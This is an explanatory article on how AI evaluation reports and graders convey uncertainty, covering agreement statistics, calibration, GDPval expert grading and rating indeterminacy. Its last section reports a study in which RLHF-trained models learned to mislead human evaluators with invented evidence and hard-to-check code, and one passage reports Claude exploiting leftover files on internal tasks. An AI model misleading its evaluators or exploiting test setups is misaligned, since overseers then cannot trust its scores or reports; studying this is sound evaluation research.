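# How Evaluation Reports and Graders Convey Uncertainty About Judgements of AI Outputs

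## Judgements about model outputs and the ways they can be wrong

To evaluate an AI model, someone gives it a series of tasks and judges the results. A large language model, which generates text in response to a written request, may produce a one-line answer, a legal memo, a computer program or the record of an hour's work in a web browser. A simple script can check a sum against the known answer, but a judge has to decide whether the reasoning in a memo is sound, and that judge is sometimes mistaken. Many of the scores that AI developers publish depend on such judgements.

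Evaluators can measure these mistakes and state the resulting uncertainty next to the score. They can also give the judge a cautionary instruction, which warns that the material may be wrong or misleading, or that judges are prone to a particular error. Either measure may change people's decisions, but it is less clear that either improves them, because a judge who becomes more suspicious will catch more errors even without becoming more perceptive.

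### Graders, rubrics and scores

A grader is the person or system that judges an output. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes code, human and model graders. Code can check whether a program passes its tests or whether a flight booking exists in the database. It is fast and repeatable, but it tends to reject valid answers that its author did not foresee. Human graders range from subject experts to paid crowd workers, and they are slow and expensive. A model grader is a language model instructed to judge another model's output. It can judge free-form text at scale, but its verdicts can vary from run to run, and Anthropic advises developers to check them closely against those of human experts.

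The grader usually receives the task, the output and a rubric, which is a set of written criteria. A rubric for a refund conversation might require that the agent explained the resolution clearly and followed the company's policy. Some graders also receive a reference answer, which is a known good solution to compare with the output. This differs from a reference label, which is the verdict that an evaluator treats as correct when checking the grader's verdict.

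Evaluators then combine single verdicts into a score. The simplest is the pass rate, the share of outputs that the grader accepts. When several graders judge one task, the evaluator may require all of them to accept the output, or may add up their weighted marks and set a pass mark. When an agent attempts a task several times, the score also depends on how many attempts must succeed. An agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts will succeed on all of three attempts about 42% of the time (0.75³) and on at least one of three about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). Anthropic considers both measures useful, the stricter one for products whose customers expect the same result every time. A reader who isn't told which measure was used could easily think the two figures describe different agents.

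### Four sources of uncertainty

A report may give a model's pass rate on legal questions as 90% when the number of questions is too small to support that figure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, treats a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) as a sample: 200 coding problems are one draw from all the problems someone might have set, and another draw would rank the models somewhat differently. Anthropic recommends that developers start with 20 to 50 tasks, since early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. With 20 tasks, however, one verdict changes the score by five percentage points. Evaluators express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would cover the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. The ordinary interval for a pass rate treats every verdict as correct, so it doesn't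 account for the grader's mistakes.

Those mistakes are a separate source of uncertainty, and adding more questions will not remove it. A grader makes a false acceptance when it approves a wrong output, and a false rejection when it rejects a right one. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model grader with human graders on answers to questions about statutes. They agreed in 88.3% of cases. In 10.8% of cases, the model grader rejected an answer that the humans accepted, often because the answer was consistent with the facts but underspecified. In the other 0.9%, it accepted an answer that the humans rejected. If the human verdicts are treated as correct, the model grader rejected 15% of the right answers and accepted 3% of the wrong ones, and it would have reported a pass rate of 62% where the humans found 72%.

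Some errors average out over many verdicts and some do not. A grader with a position bias, for example, favours whichever of two answers comes first. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reversed the order of answers and found that a small model changed 32% of its verdicts and a much stronger one changed 14.7%. Adding graders and taking a majority vote helps less when their errors overlap. If three graders are each correct 82% of the time and err independently, their majority is correct about 91% of the time; if they all err on the same items, it stays at 82%. In the paper's experiments, the model graders' errors overlapped, so the results were closer to the second case.

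Even a careful grader may have to judge an output on which competent people disagree. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how three examiners and three language models marked the same 15 essay answers from the Thai bar examination. The examiners agreed with one another much less than the models did, but the gap came from three answers on points the regulations don't cover. On the other twelve, the two panels were about equally consistent. The overall gap therefore doesn't show that the models marked better. On the three disputed answers, the models may have agreed only because they shared a tendency, and calling any of the examiners wrong would require a reference label that nobody has.

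Finally, the test may not measure what the report claims. Measurement specialists call this a problem of validity, and Stanford AIMS Lab compares it to a thermometer that consistently reads two degrees too high. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by examining files left over from earlier attempts. Even if a grader had judged every output correctly, the score would still have overstated Claude's ability to do the work unaided.

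Several of these problems can occur together. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research. Anthropic reports that the grading penalised "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that chance made some results impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs the score was 95%, which is outside any plausible confidence interval around the original 42%. The evaluators had also given the model less restrictive tools, so bad grading did not cause the whole 53-point increase.

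### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Trustworthy reference labels are expensive, so evaluators often report how well graders match one another. Agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. It can be high by luck alone: two graders who each accept 90% of outputs at random will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected if each grader handed out verdicts at random in his or her usual proportions, the formula is

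κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two graders judge 100 outputs. They both accept 85, both reject 5, and disagree on the other 10, with each grader accepting 5 of those. Their agreement is 0.90. Each accepts 90 outputs, so chance agreement, pₑ, is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. If they had both accepted 45 and both rejected 45, with the same 10 disagreements, agreement would still be 0.90 but kappa would be 0.80.

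When nearly all outputs deserve the same verdict, kappa can be very low even though the graders rarely differ. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), which uses questions from Japan's national school assessment, reports 70% agreement but a kappa of 0.00 between two human graders on one model's mathematics answers, and attributes the low kappa to this imbalance. If one grader accepted all ten of ten answers and another accepted seven, they would produce these figures. Agreement and kappa are therefore best read together, alongside the share of outputs each grader accepted.

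In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, two human reviewers agreed on 94.5% of 200 verdicts (kappa 0.82). The model grader agreed with one reviewer on 89.5% (kappa 0.69) and with the other on 87.0% (kappa 0.64), and most of its errors were accepting wrong answers. *BLUEX v2* describes this slight leniency as preferable to strictness when the purpose is to rank models. That holds only if the grader is equally lenient towards every model. If it tends to accept wrong answers that are fluent, the most fluent model will gain the most.

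Even high agreement between graders does not establish that they are correct. Two graders with the same bias will agree closely and both be wrong, so Stanford AIMS Lab recommends checking graders against a set of human verdicts. Evaluators can also use these verdicts as trusted reference labels to estimate a grader's error rates and correct the pass rate for those errors.

### Calibration and the Brier score

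A grader may state a confidence along with a verdict. The grader is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its verdicts that are correct. For example, nine in ten of the verdicts it gives at 90% confidence should be right. The Brier score measures how close the stated confidences are to the actual outcomes. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that a verdict is correct and the outcome, which is 1 if the verdict was correct and 0 if it was not. A perfect score is 0, and a grader who always states 50% confidence scores 0.25.

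A grader can be well calibrated without its confidence showing which verdicts to recheck. A grader who gets 82 of 100 verdicts right and attaches "82% sure" to every one is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.148, but the confidence is the same for right and wrong verdicts. A second grader, also right 82 times, says 95% on 60 verdicts (57 of them correct) and 62.5% on the other 40 (25 correct). This grader is just as well calibrated and has a better Brier score of 0.122, and a supervisor can tell that the 40 less confident verdicts are the ones to recheck first. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, makes the related objection that common calibration measures mix a model's ability to distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones with its general tendency to sound confident or cautious.

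### Discrimination and the threshold

The same separation applies to verdicts. Signal detection theory describes yes-or-no decisions made from uncertain evidence. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* applies it to doctors deciding whether to refer a patient for possible cancer. Patients who need a referral usually look more worrying than those who do not, but the two groups overlap. The doctor refers anyone above some level of worry. If the doctor raises that level, they refer fewer healthy patients but miss more sick ones. The doctor can reduce both errors at once only by getting better at telling the two groups apart.

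For a grader, discrimination is the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, and a threshold shift is a change in how readily the grader accepts anything, with discrimination unchanged. The usual measure of discrimination is d′ ("d-prime"). Let H be the share of right outputs that the grader accepts and F the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a distance in standard deviations on a bell curve. The position of the threshold, the criterion c, is −½[z(H) + z(F)]. On this definition, a higher c means a grader who is harder to satisfy.

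In an invented case, 80 of 100 outputs are right and 20 are wrong. One grader judges the outputs three times, first without a warning, then after a cautionary instruction, and then after a better one.

| | No warning | First warning | Better warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 76 | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| Correct verdicts (of 100) | 82 | 80 | 88 |
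| Reported pass rate | 90% | 80% | 84% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.90 |
| Kappa with the reference labels | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.59 |

The first warning cuts false acceptances from 14 to 10 but raises false rejections from 4 to 10, so the number of correct verdicts falls from 82 to 80. The grader becomes stricter, with c rising from −1.08 to −0.58, but its ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones (d′) barely changes. The better warning removes six false acceptances without changing the verdicts on right outputs, and d′ rises sharply.

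The other rows of the table show how a summary figure can mislead. After the first warning, the reported pass rate equals the true share of right outputs, 80%, only because ten false acceptances and ten false rejections cancel out. Kappa improves even though the grader makes more mistakes.

The first warning can still be useful. As *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains, an observer can adjust the criterion to the payoffs of the possible outcomes. The first warning avoids 4 false acceptances but adds 6 false rejections, so it is worth using whenever a false acceptance does more than 6 / 4 = 1.5 times as much harm as a false rejection. That is probably true of a medical answer that a patient will act on, but it may not be true of a draft email.

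The ratio of 1.5 depends on the share of outputs that are wrong. If half were wrong and the grader's error rates stayed the same, the warning would prevent 10 false acceptances per 100 outputs and add fewer than 4 false rejections, so it would be worthwhile even if a false acceptance were the less harmful error. If only 5 in 100 were wrong, a false acceptance would have to be about seven times as harmful as a false rejection for the warning to be worthwhile.

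Experiments with model graders have produced something close to a pure threshold shift. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations came with an account of the steps the recommending model claimed to have taken. When the reviews did not name their restaurants, accuracy fell from 0.80 with no account to 0.70 with the most elaborate one, because the graders rejected 60% of the correct recommendations instead of 39%. They still caught nearly every error, and d′ went from 2.42 to 2.68. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations, the benefit of a detailed account offsets its harm only if a missed error is about fifteen times as bad as a false rejection.

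The effect varied considerably between models. Two Claude models changed little, while one open-weight model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, and it was about as confident in those false rejections (94.4 on a scale of 100) as in its correct acceptances (94.9). The errors were easy to catch because the review that exposed each one was always displayed. Graders missed so few errors that the estimates of d′ are rather fragile. Every grader had read that the assistant is sometimes wrong, so the results do not isolate the warning's effect.

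*Represented but misread* (2026) tested the separation more directly, by trying to bias language models towards one answer when they judged texts. The criterion moved reliably in all 14 usable comparisons and d′ in only 3. In one manipulation, the models were told how common one answer was. Changing that share from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16, and an ideal judge would adjust by that amount for every text. Models that had only had their initial training adjusted too little. After the further training that turns such models into assistants, five of six adjusted too much. A warning may therefore shift a grader's judgements in the sensible direction, but too far.

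### What a trial of a warning must include

A trial of a warning must include both right and wrong outputs. If the invented grader had judged only the 20 wrong outputs, the first warning would have appeared to raise accuracy from 30% to 50%, and an instruction to reject everything would have scored 100%.

In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) studied 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw fact-checks, tips for spotting false news or news coverage of misinformation, then rated both true and false claims. In the United States and Poland, the interventions generally lowered belief in both. If participants had rated only false claims, the interventions would have looked like a success. The effects in Hong Kong were largely insignificant, and those in the United States had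 disappeared a week later.

Whether added suspicion helps also depends on how sceptical people already are. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles and found that people distinguish true from false news fairly well and err, on average, towards doubting true news. More suspicion is a poor remedy for such readers, but it may suit a grader who starts out accepting 70% of the wrong outputs, like the one in the invented example.

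The mix of true and false items in a trial can affect the result. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, cites a meta-analysis in which inoculation, a form of advance warning about misleading material, improved people's ability to tell true from false. It also raises the possibility that the design of such studies may cause some of the general scepticism they find. Participants who see mostly false items have good reason to become suspicious, whatever warning they were given.

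## Experts grading professional work: GDPval and the forms raters fill in

Much professional work has no single correct version. Two competent lawyers given the same facts will write different memos, and a grader has to decide which would serve the client better. OpenAI built its benchmark GDPval around comparisons of this kind. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation, and bases its headline scores on them.

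### How the experts graded

OpenAI required its experts to have at least four years' experience in their occupation, and they averaged 14. It recruited them through LinkedIn and direct outreach, and accepted about one applicant in ten. All applicants were screened with an interview, and graders also completed a questionnaire on their occupation. Most of the experts lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and they earned at least $40 an hour. None of the paper's authors worked as graders.

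GDPval graders saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, some by models and some by human professionals. They ranked the deliverables by how well each fulfilled the request. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, the possible verdicts were "better", "as good as" and "worse than". Comparisons took more than an hour on average, and graders wrote a justification for each choice.

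The grading was only partly blind. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style or content, and Patwardhan and colleagues concede that an expert could sometimes have guessed the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader who recognised machine work and disliked it would have marked it down.

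Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. That gives nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. The headline figure is the share of comparisons in which the expert judged the model's work better than or as good as the human's. Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 47.6%. The first version of the paper described this as "just over half" of the tasks, and the conference version corrected it to "just under half".

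Even the corrected phrase makes Claude's work look slightly closer to the professionals' than it was. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If a tenth of the comparisons were ties, an equal model would win 45%, tie 10% and score 55%. Experts preferred the human's work to Claude's in 52.4% of comparisons.

The sampling error on the 47.6% figure is somewhere between about 2.2 and 6.6 percentage points either way at 95% confidence, depending on how correlated the nine verdicts on each task are. The lower bound applies if all 1,980 verdicts are independent, and the upper bound applies if the nine verdicts on each task provide no more information than one.

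### What 71% agreement means

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues score a model win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a human win as 0. For two graders with scores H₁ and H₂,

agreement = average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

A pair of experts scores 1 if they give the same verdict, 0 if they give opposite verdicts, and 0.5 if only one of them calls a tie. On this measure, agreement between experts averaged 70.8%. Agreement between the experts and OpenAI's automated grader, which is based on GPT-5, averaged 65.7%.

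The half credit makes these percentages hard to interpret. A figure of 70.8% could mean that 29% of pairs took opposite sides, or that 58% were one step apart and none took opposite sides. A grader who always answered "tie" would score at least 50%.

Chance agreement is also high when one side nearly always wins. GPT-4o, the weakest model on OpenAI's list of win rates, produced work that beat the human's in only 12.5% of comparisons, so its chance agreement would be 78%, leaving ties aside. Patwardhan and colleagues report the highest agreement for the least capable models and give the rarity of wins as one reason. They consider Cohen's kappa less suitable for ordered verdicts, so they did not use it to correct for chance, although weighted versions of kappa exist for such verdicts.

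These figures measure agreement, and estimating accuracy from them requires assumptions. Assume that every comparison has a correct verdict, that there are no ties, and that each expert independently finds the correct verdict with the same probability p. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is p² + (1 − p)². An agreement of 70.8% then implies that each expert is right about 82% of the time. Under the same assumptions, the automated grader is right about 74% of the time, so the five-point gap in agreement corresponds to an eight-point gap in accuracy.

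The assumptions are doubtful. If two deliverables are good in different ways, experts who disagree may both be right, and 82% is too low. If the experts share a bias, perhaps towards polished documents, they will agree on wrong verdicts, and 82% is too high. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain text but 45% to 48% on Excel, PDF and PowerPoint files. The Decoder suggests that neat formatting can win points even when the content is no better. That may be so, but Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the plain-text tasks come from different occupations and involve different work. A proper test would give graders the same content in plain and polished versions. Layout is also part of what a client pays for, so some preference for it is legitimate.

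Even random mistakes by graders affect the win rate. When the human's work is better in most comparisons, there are more human wins to misjudge than model wins, so the mistakes push the model's score up towards 50%. If experts are right 82% of the time, a model whose work was better in 33% of comparisons would win 39%, which is GPT-5's published rate. But the error rate can't be 18% for every model, because then even a model whose work was always worse would win 18% of comparisons, and GPT-4o scored less than that. Experts presumably make fewer mistakes when one deliverable is plainly worse.

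To check some of the verdicts, OpenAI asked other experts in the occupation how bad GPT-5's work was in a subset of the comparisons it had lost. In about 23% of the ratings, the second expert considered the model's work better. Adding these reversals to GPT-5's score would be a mistake, because OpenAI rechecked only losses. Rechecking the wins would probably have reversed some of those too.

The same exercise shows that a win rate can be very different from a pass rate. The second experts called about 29% of the losing work bad or catastrophic (about 3% catastrophic) and nearly half "acceptable but subpar", so a professional could have used much of the work that lost. A win also doesn't establish that the model's work was usable, since the human deliverable may have been poor too.

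### How the grading stands now

OpenAI still recommends human expert graders for GDPval, but few evaluators can afford them. Patwardhan and colleagues report that a review takes 109 minutes and costs $86 on average. At that rate, the 1,980 comparisons for one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000. This is an upper estimate, because the 109 minutes is for a grader's first comparison on a task, and later ones are probably quicker.

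The automated grader receives the request, the reference files, both deliverables and a rubric. Experts wrote the rubrics, and a second expert from the occupation reviewed each one. OpenAI doesn't regard the grader as a full substitute for experts and marks 12 of the 220 public tasks as ungradable, some because the grader has no internet access. The grader also agrees less with experts on outputs from the stronger OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with earlier evidence that models favour their own outputs. This makes the grader least dependable for comparing OpenAI's best model with a competitor's.

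Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* ranks newer models on the 220 public tasks. According to *GDPval-AA v2*, the firm grades the work automatically instead of paying experts. It reports Elo ratings, which come from chess and use the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 led with 1777 and Claude Opus 4.7 had 1753. On the usual Elo scale, a 24-point lead means winning about 53% of direct comparisons. The ratings compare models only with one another, whereas GDPval's original purpose was to compare them directly with professionals. The 66% agreement of OpenAI's automated grader also doesn't show that another firm's grader is reliable.

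### Items with more than one defensible verdict

A GDPval grader could declare a tie, which means that the two deliverables are equally good. But a grader might think that either deliverable could reasonably win, depending on whether the client cares more about the analysis or the presentation. That grader would still have to pick a winner or declare a tie, and neither choice would show that the grader was unsure.

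Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this condition rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). It differs from ordinary disagreement because one person can regard several verdicts as correct. This can happen when the item lacks context, such as a comment that could be a joke between friends or an insult from a stranger. It can also happen when the criterion is vague, as "toxic" is if the instructions don't define it fully. Most protocols still use forced choice, in which the grader must select exactly one option. Guerdan and colleagues propose that graders instead mark every option that could reasonably apply. They call the marked options a response set.

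A forced choice discards information that extra graders can't restore. Suppose that 20% of graders consider a comment clearly toxic, 50% consider it clearly not toxic, and 30% think either verdict reasonable. If the undecided graders split evenly when forced to choose, the result is 35% "toxic" and 65% "not toxic". The result would be the same if 35% of graders were sure that the comment was toxic and the rest were sure that it wasn't. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how graders choose, an evaluator can recover the response sets (the answers each grader considers reasonable) from forced choices only if the form has an option for every possible set. For a yes-or-no question, adding a "maybe" option is enough, provided that the instructions tell graders to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. GDPval's three verdicts can combine into seven sets, so its form would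 need seven options.

The loss matters most when an evaluator uses human verdicts to choose a model grader. People and models may resolve their doubts differently, as in this invented example with a single comment.

| | Only "toxic" reasonable | Only "not toxic" reasonable | Both reasonable | "Toxic" under forced choice | "Toxic" in the response set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 20% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
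| Model grader A | 20% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Model grader B | 20% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

When in doubt, the human graders here choose "not toxic" and model grader A chooses "toxic". Under forced choice, model grader B matches the humans perfectly and A differs from them by 30 points. The response sets reverse this ranking, because A's match the humans' exactly and B's show none of the humans' doubt. A moderator who wants to remove anything that a reasonable person could find toxic would do much better with A.

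Guerdan and colleagues found reversals of this kind in real data. They compared eight commercial language models as graders across 11 tasks, including judgements of relevance, factual accuracy and toxicity. On a set of online comments, Mistral Small ranked first of the eight at grading toxicity when they used response sets, but seventh under forced choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice, although its decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones than Mistral Small's. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers nine models and gives a gap of up to 31%. These are the largest gaps, not typical ones. Developers have since replaced these models, but their individual rankings matter less than how much the rankings could change with the form.

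The results also depend on accepting response sets as the standard. Guerdan and colleagues argue that the person who uses the verdicts should decide what happens to doubtful items, since a moderator and a researcher may want them handled differently. This is persuasive when many people will use the same grader for different purposes, but less so when an evaluator has one purpose and can write the rule into the instructions, for example "if in doubt, mark as toxic". The graders then have only one correct option for each doubtful comment. Response sets also have a practical weakness, because a tired grader can tick both boxes to avoid thinking about a hard case.

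It is unclear how much of the disagreement in GDPval comes from questions with no single right answer. Graders rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified and 8% as underspecified, so vague requests probably explain little of it. But even a precise request may not settle how to weigh a formatting fault against a better analysis, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that experts often considered style and appearance alongside correctness.

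### How many graders each item needs

If people legitimately disagree about an item, one grader will not reveal it, and three may not either. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes work at Google Research on how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more graders per item. Their simulator draws on real verdicts about subjective questions, including toxicity labels for 107,620 social media comments and safety ratings by 123 people of 350 chatbot conversations. It compares two models that are known to differ and tests whether the evaluation detects the difference at the 5% significance level. Korn and Welty varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the graders per item from 1 to 500.

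They found that the usual one to five graders per item were often too few, and that reliable results often required more than ten. The best way to divide the budget between items and graders depended on the measure. Adding items helped more when measuring whether a model matched the majority verdict, while adding graders helped more when measuring whether it matched the whole range of human opinion. With the right division, about 1,000 verdicts in total could be enough, but a bad division could give unreliable results even with more verdicts.

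A simple formula shows why breadth suits an average score. With N items and K graders per item, the variance of the average is

B / N + W / (N × K)

where B is the variance between items and W is the variance between graders judging the same item. If a budget fixes N × K at 1,000, the second term stays the same and only more items reduce the first. Take B = 0.10 and W = 0.15. One grader on each of 1,000 items gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, while ten graders on each of 100 items give 3.4 points.

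One grader per item, however, gives no information about how opinion divides on that item, and three give very little. If 60% of potential graders would accept an output and 40% would reject it, a panel of three will still be unanimous 28% of the time. A reader who sees three matching verdicts could easily mistake the item for a clear case.

GDPval had nine comparisons per task, but only three experts judged any one deliverable. By Korn and Welty's standard, that is too few to show how professionals' opinions of it vary. Three may be enough to estimate an average win rate, where having only 220 tasks could limit precision more. Their standard comes from questions about toxicity, safety and similar matters, where people's backgrounds strongly affect their answers, so accountants judging a spreadsheet may not need as many graders. Korn and Welty also test only whether an evaluation would reliably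 find a difference between two models, not whether the graders would favour the right one.

### When disagreement is a mistake

An older and simpler view is that graders disagree because someone made a mistake, such as overlooking an error message or misreading the request. If so, recording several verdicts as defensible would preserve that mistake when the evaluator should remove it.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence for this view. Three experts judged the work of three AI coding systems on 55 programming tasks with 365 separate requirements. They discussed basic standards beforehand but had minimal instructions. Two experts disagreed on about 10% to 30% of the requirements, depending on the pair and the system. The three then presented their evidence to one another and argued until they agreed on every requirement. Zhuge and colleagues used this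 consensus as the reference label and counted each departure from it as an error.

On one of the coding systems, the least accurate expert differed from the consensus in 23.77% of verdicts, and the most accurate in about 9%. A majority vote of the three experts' original verdicts had an error rate of 6.01%, only about three percentage points lower than the best expert's. If the three had made their mistakes independently, the vote would have been wrong about 5.7% of the time. This suggests that the experts' errors overlapped little.

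But the reference labels came from the same three people. If all three had missed a bug, they would not have discussed it, and the consensus would have contained the mistake. The consensus also overruled the majority on 6% of the requirements. One expert may have found evidence that the other two had missed, or may have been more persuasive. Zhuge and colleagues acknowledge that the consensus probably still contained some errors, and that some disagreements were about how to resolve an ambiguity.

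They recommend a round of debate for small panels, or a majority vote among more than five experts. They prefer debate because experts are expensive. The first round took an estimated 58 hours, or about 19 per expert, and the debate took another 28.5. Expanding the panel from three experts to five instead would have added about 39 hours.

Training can prevent some mistakes. OpenAI held live training calls on grading standards for the experts who wrote GDPval's tasks, and its staff watched for careless workers. But training can make graders agree more often without making them more accurate. If a trainer tells everyone to prefer the shorter memo, for example, agreement will rise whether or not the shorter memo is better.

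Adjudication, in which graders or a senior expert examine the evidence behind a disagreement, can help to separate mistakes from questions that have no single right answer. A grader who overlooked a broken formula will usually withdraw the verdict once shown the error. If two graders still disagree after seeing the same evidence, as the Thai bar examiners did on points that the regulations left open, the evaluator has more reason to think that both verdicts are defensible. This distinction is lost in a majority vote, which reduces a two-to-one split to a single verdict in both cases.

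### What to record for each item

An evaluator should keep each grader's first verdict, made before any discussion and stored under an anonymous identifier. If the evaluator keeps only the majority verdict, nobody can recover the individual ones. Readers can also use the identifiers to spot a grader who is consistently stricter or less careful than the rest. If the graders debate afterwards, the evaluator should record their final verdicts separately, so that readers can see how many changed and in which direction.

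The form should let graders mark more than one verdict as defensible, and it should have a separate "cannot tell" option for graders who can't open a file or lack the necessary expertise. Neither response should count as a tie. An item marked "cannot tell" needs another grader, whereas an item with two defensible verdicts may need a clearer rubric.

The report must then explain how it counted the "cannot tell" verdicts. Suppose that graders accept 70 of 100 outputs, reject 20 and answer "cannot tell" for 10. The pass rate is 78% if the evaluator drops those 10, 70% if the evaluator counts them as rejections and 80% if the evaluator counts them as acceptances. The 78% figure may be too high because graders are more likely to be stuck on difficult or badly presented work.

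A rating form needs a separate field for confidence, because a grader can be quite sure that two verdicts are both defensible. Probabilities are more useful here than phrases such as "fairly confident", because the evaluator can later check how well calibrated they were.

Finally, graders should give a reason for each verdict, as GDPval's experts did. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted these reasons into types of failure and found broken formatting in 5.05% of GPT-5's samples and factual errors in 2.22%. An adjudicator also needs reasons to settle a disagreement. A colleague can check "The total in the third sheet leaves out March" in a minute, while "less professional" gives them very little to check. Writing a specific reason adds almost no time to the hour or more a grader spends reading the work.

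## People approving wrong answers after a model was trained on human feedback

Developers use human judgements to train models as well as to score them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's judgements of a model's outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the original model so that its outputs get higher scores from the reward model. If people tend to approve a certain kind of wrong answer, this training can make such answers more common, and the people who evaluate the finished model will probably tend to approve them too.

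Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, and compared the verdicts with reference labels.

### How the evaluators worked

On the reading task, an evaluator saw a passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. The evaluator had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which takes roughly 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. The reference labels came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit.

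On the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program solved a stated problem. They could run the program and write their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

Wen and colleagues hired 45 freelancers for the reading task and 20 students for the programming task. Everyone practised on ten items. The researchers then dismissed people who were careless, cheated or blindly agreed with the model, which left 35 readers and 10 programmers. None of them knew whether the model had produced an output before or after training, and nobody judged the same question twice. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

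The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward. The task-specific reward came from a model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about similar reading questions. The general reward came from a model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' replies. For programming, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

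### More approval without more correct answers

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +18.3 points |

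The false acceptance rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the increase.

The evaluators became worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, not just more lenient. Greater leniency alone would have led them to accept more right outputs too. When correctness stays the same, accepting one more wrong program adds one approval and one error. On programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4, so nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. By the same arithmetic, with the general reward, evaluators accepted about eight more wrong answers per 100 outputs and only one more right answer. With the task-specific reward, they accepted about eleven more wrong answers and rejected about five more right ones.

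After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time. Some of those errors may have been "not sure" answers, which counted as rejecting the output. Even before training, the evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time, so three minutes was too short for many of these questions.

Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' comments to find out what had convinced them. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training the evidence was more relevant and the arguments were more consistent. Before training, an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which evaluators easily noticed. After training, the programming model wrote more tangled programs with fewer obvious errors. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed.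 One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests, and the evaluator was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

### What the time limit and the small panel leave open

Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so their results can't show how many errors more time would have prevented. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the increase in errors. The readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. People can find the right answers when they have time, as the groups who supplied the reference labels did, although those groups weren't also reading a model's argument for the wrong answer.

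The result therefore applies best to quick judgements, such as votes by website users who spend a minute on each reply. GDPval's experts, who spent more than an hour on a comparison, may be much harder to mislead.

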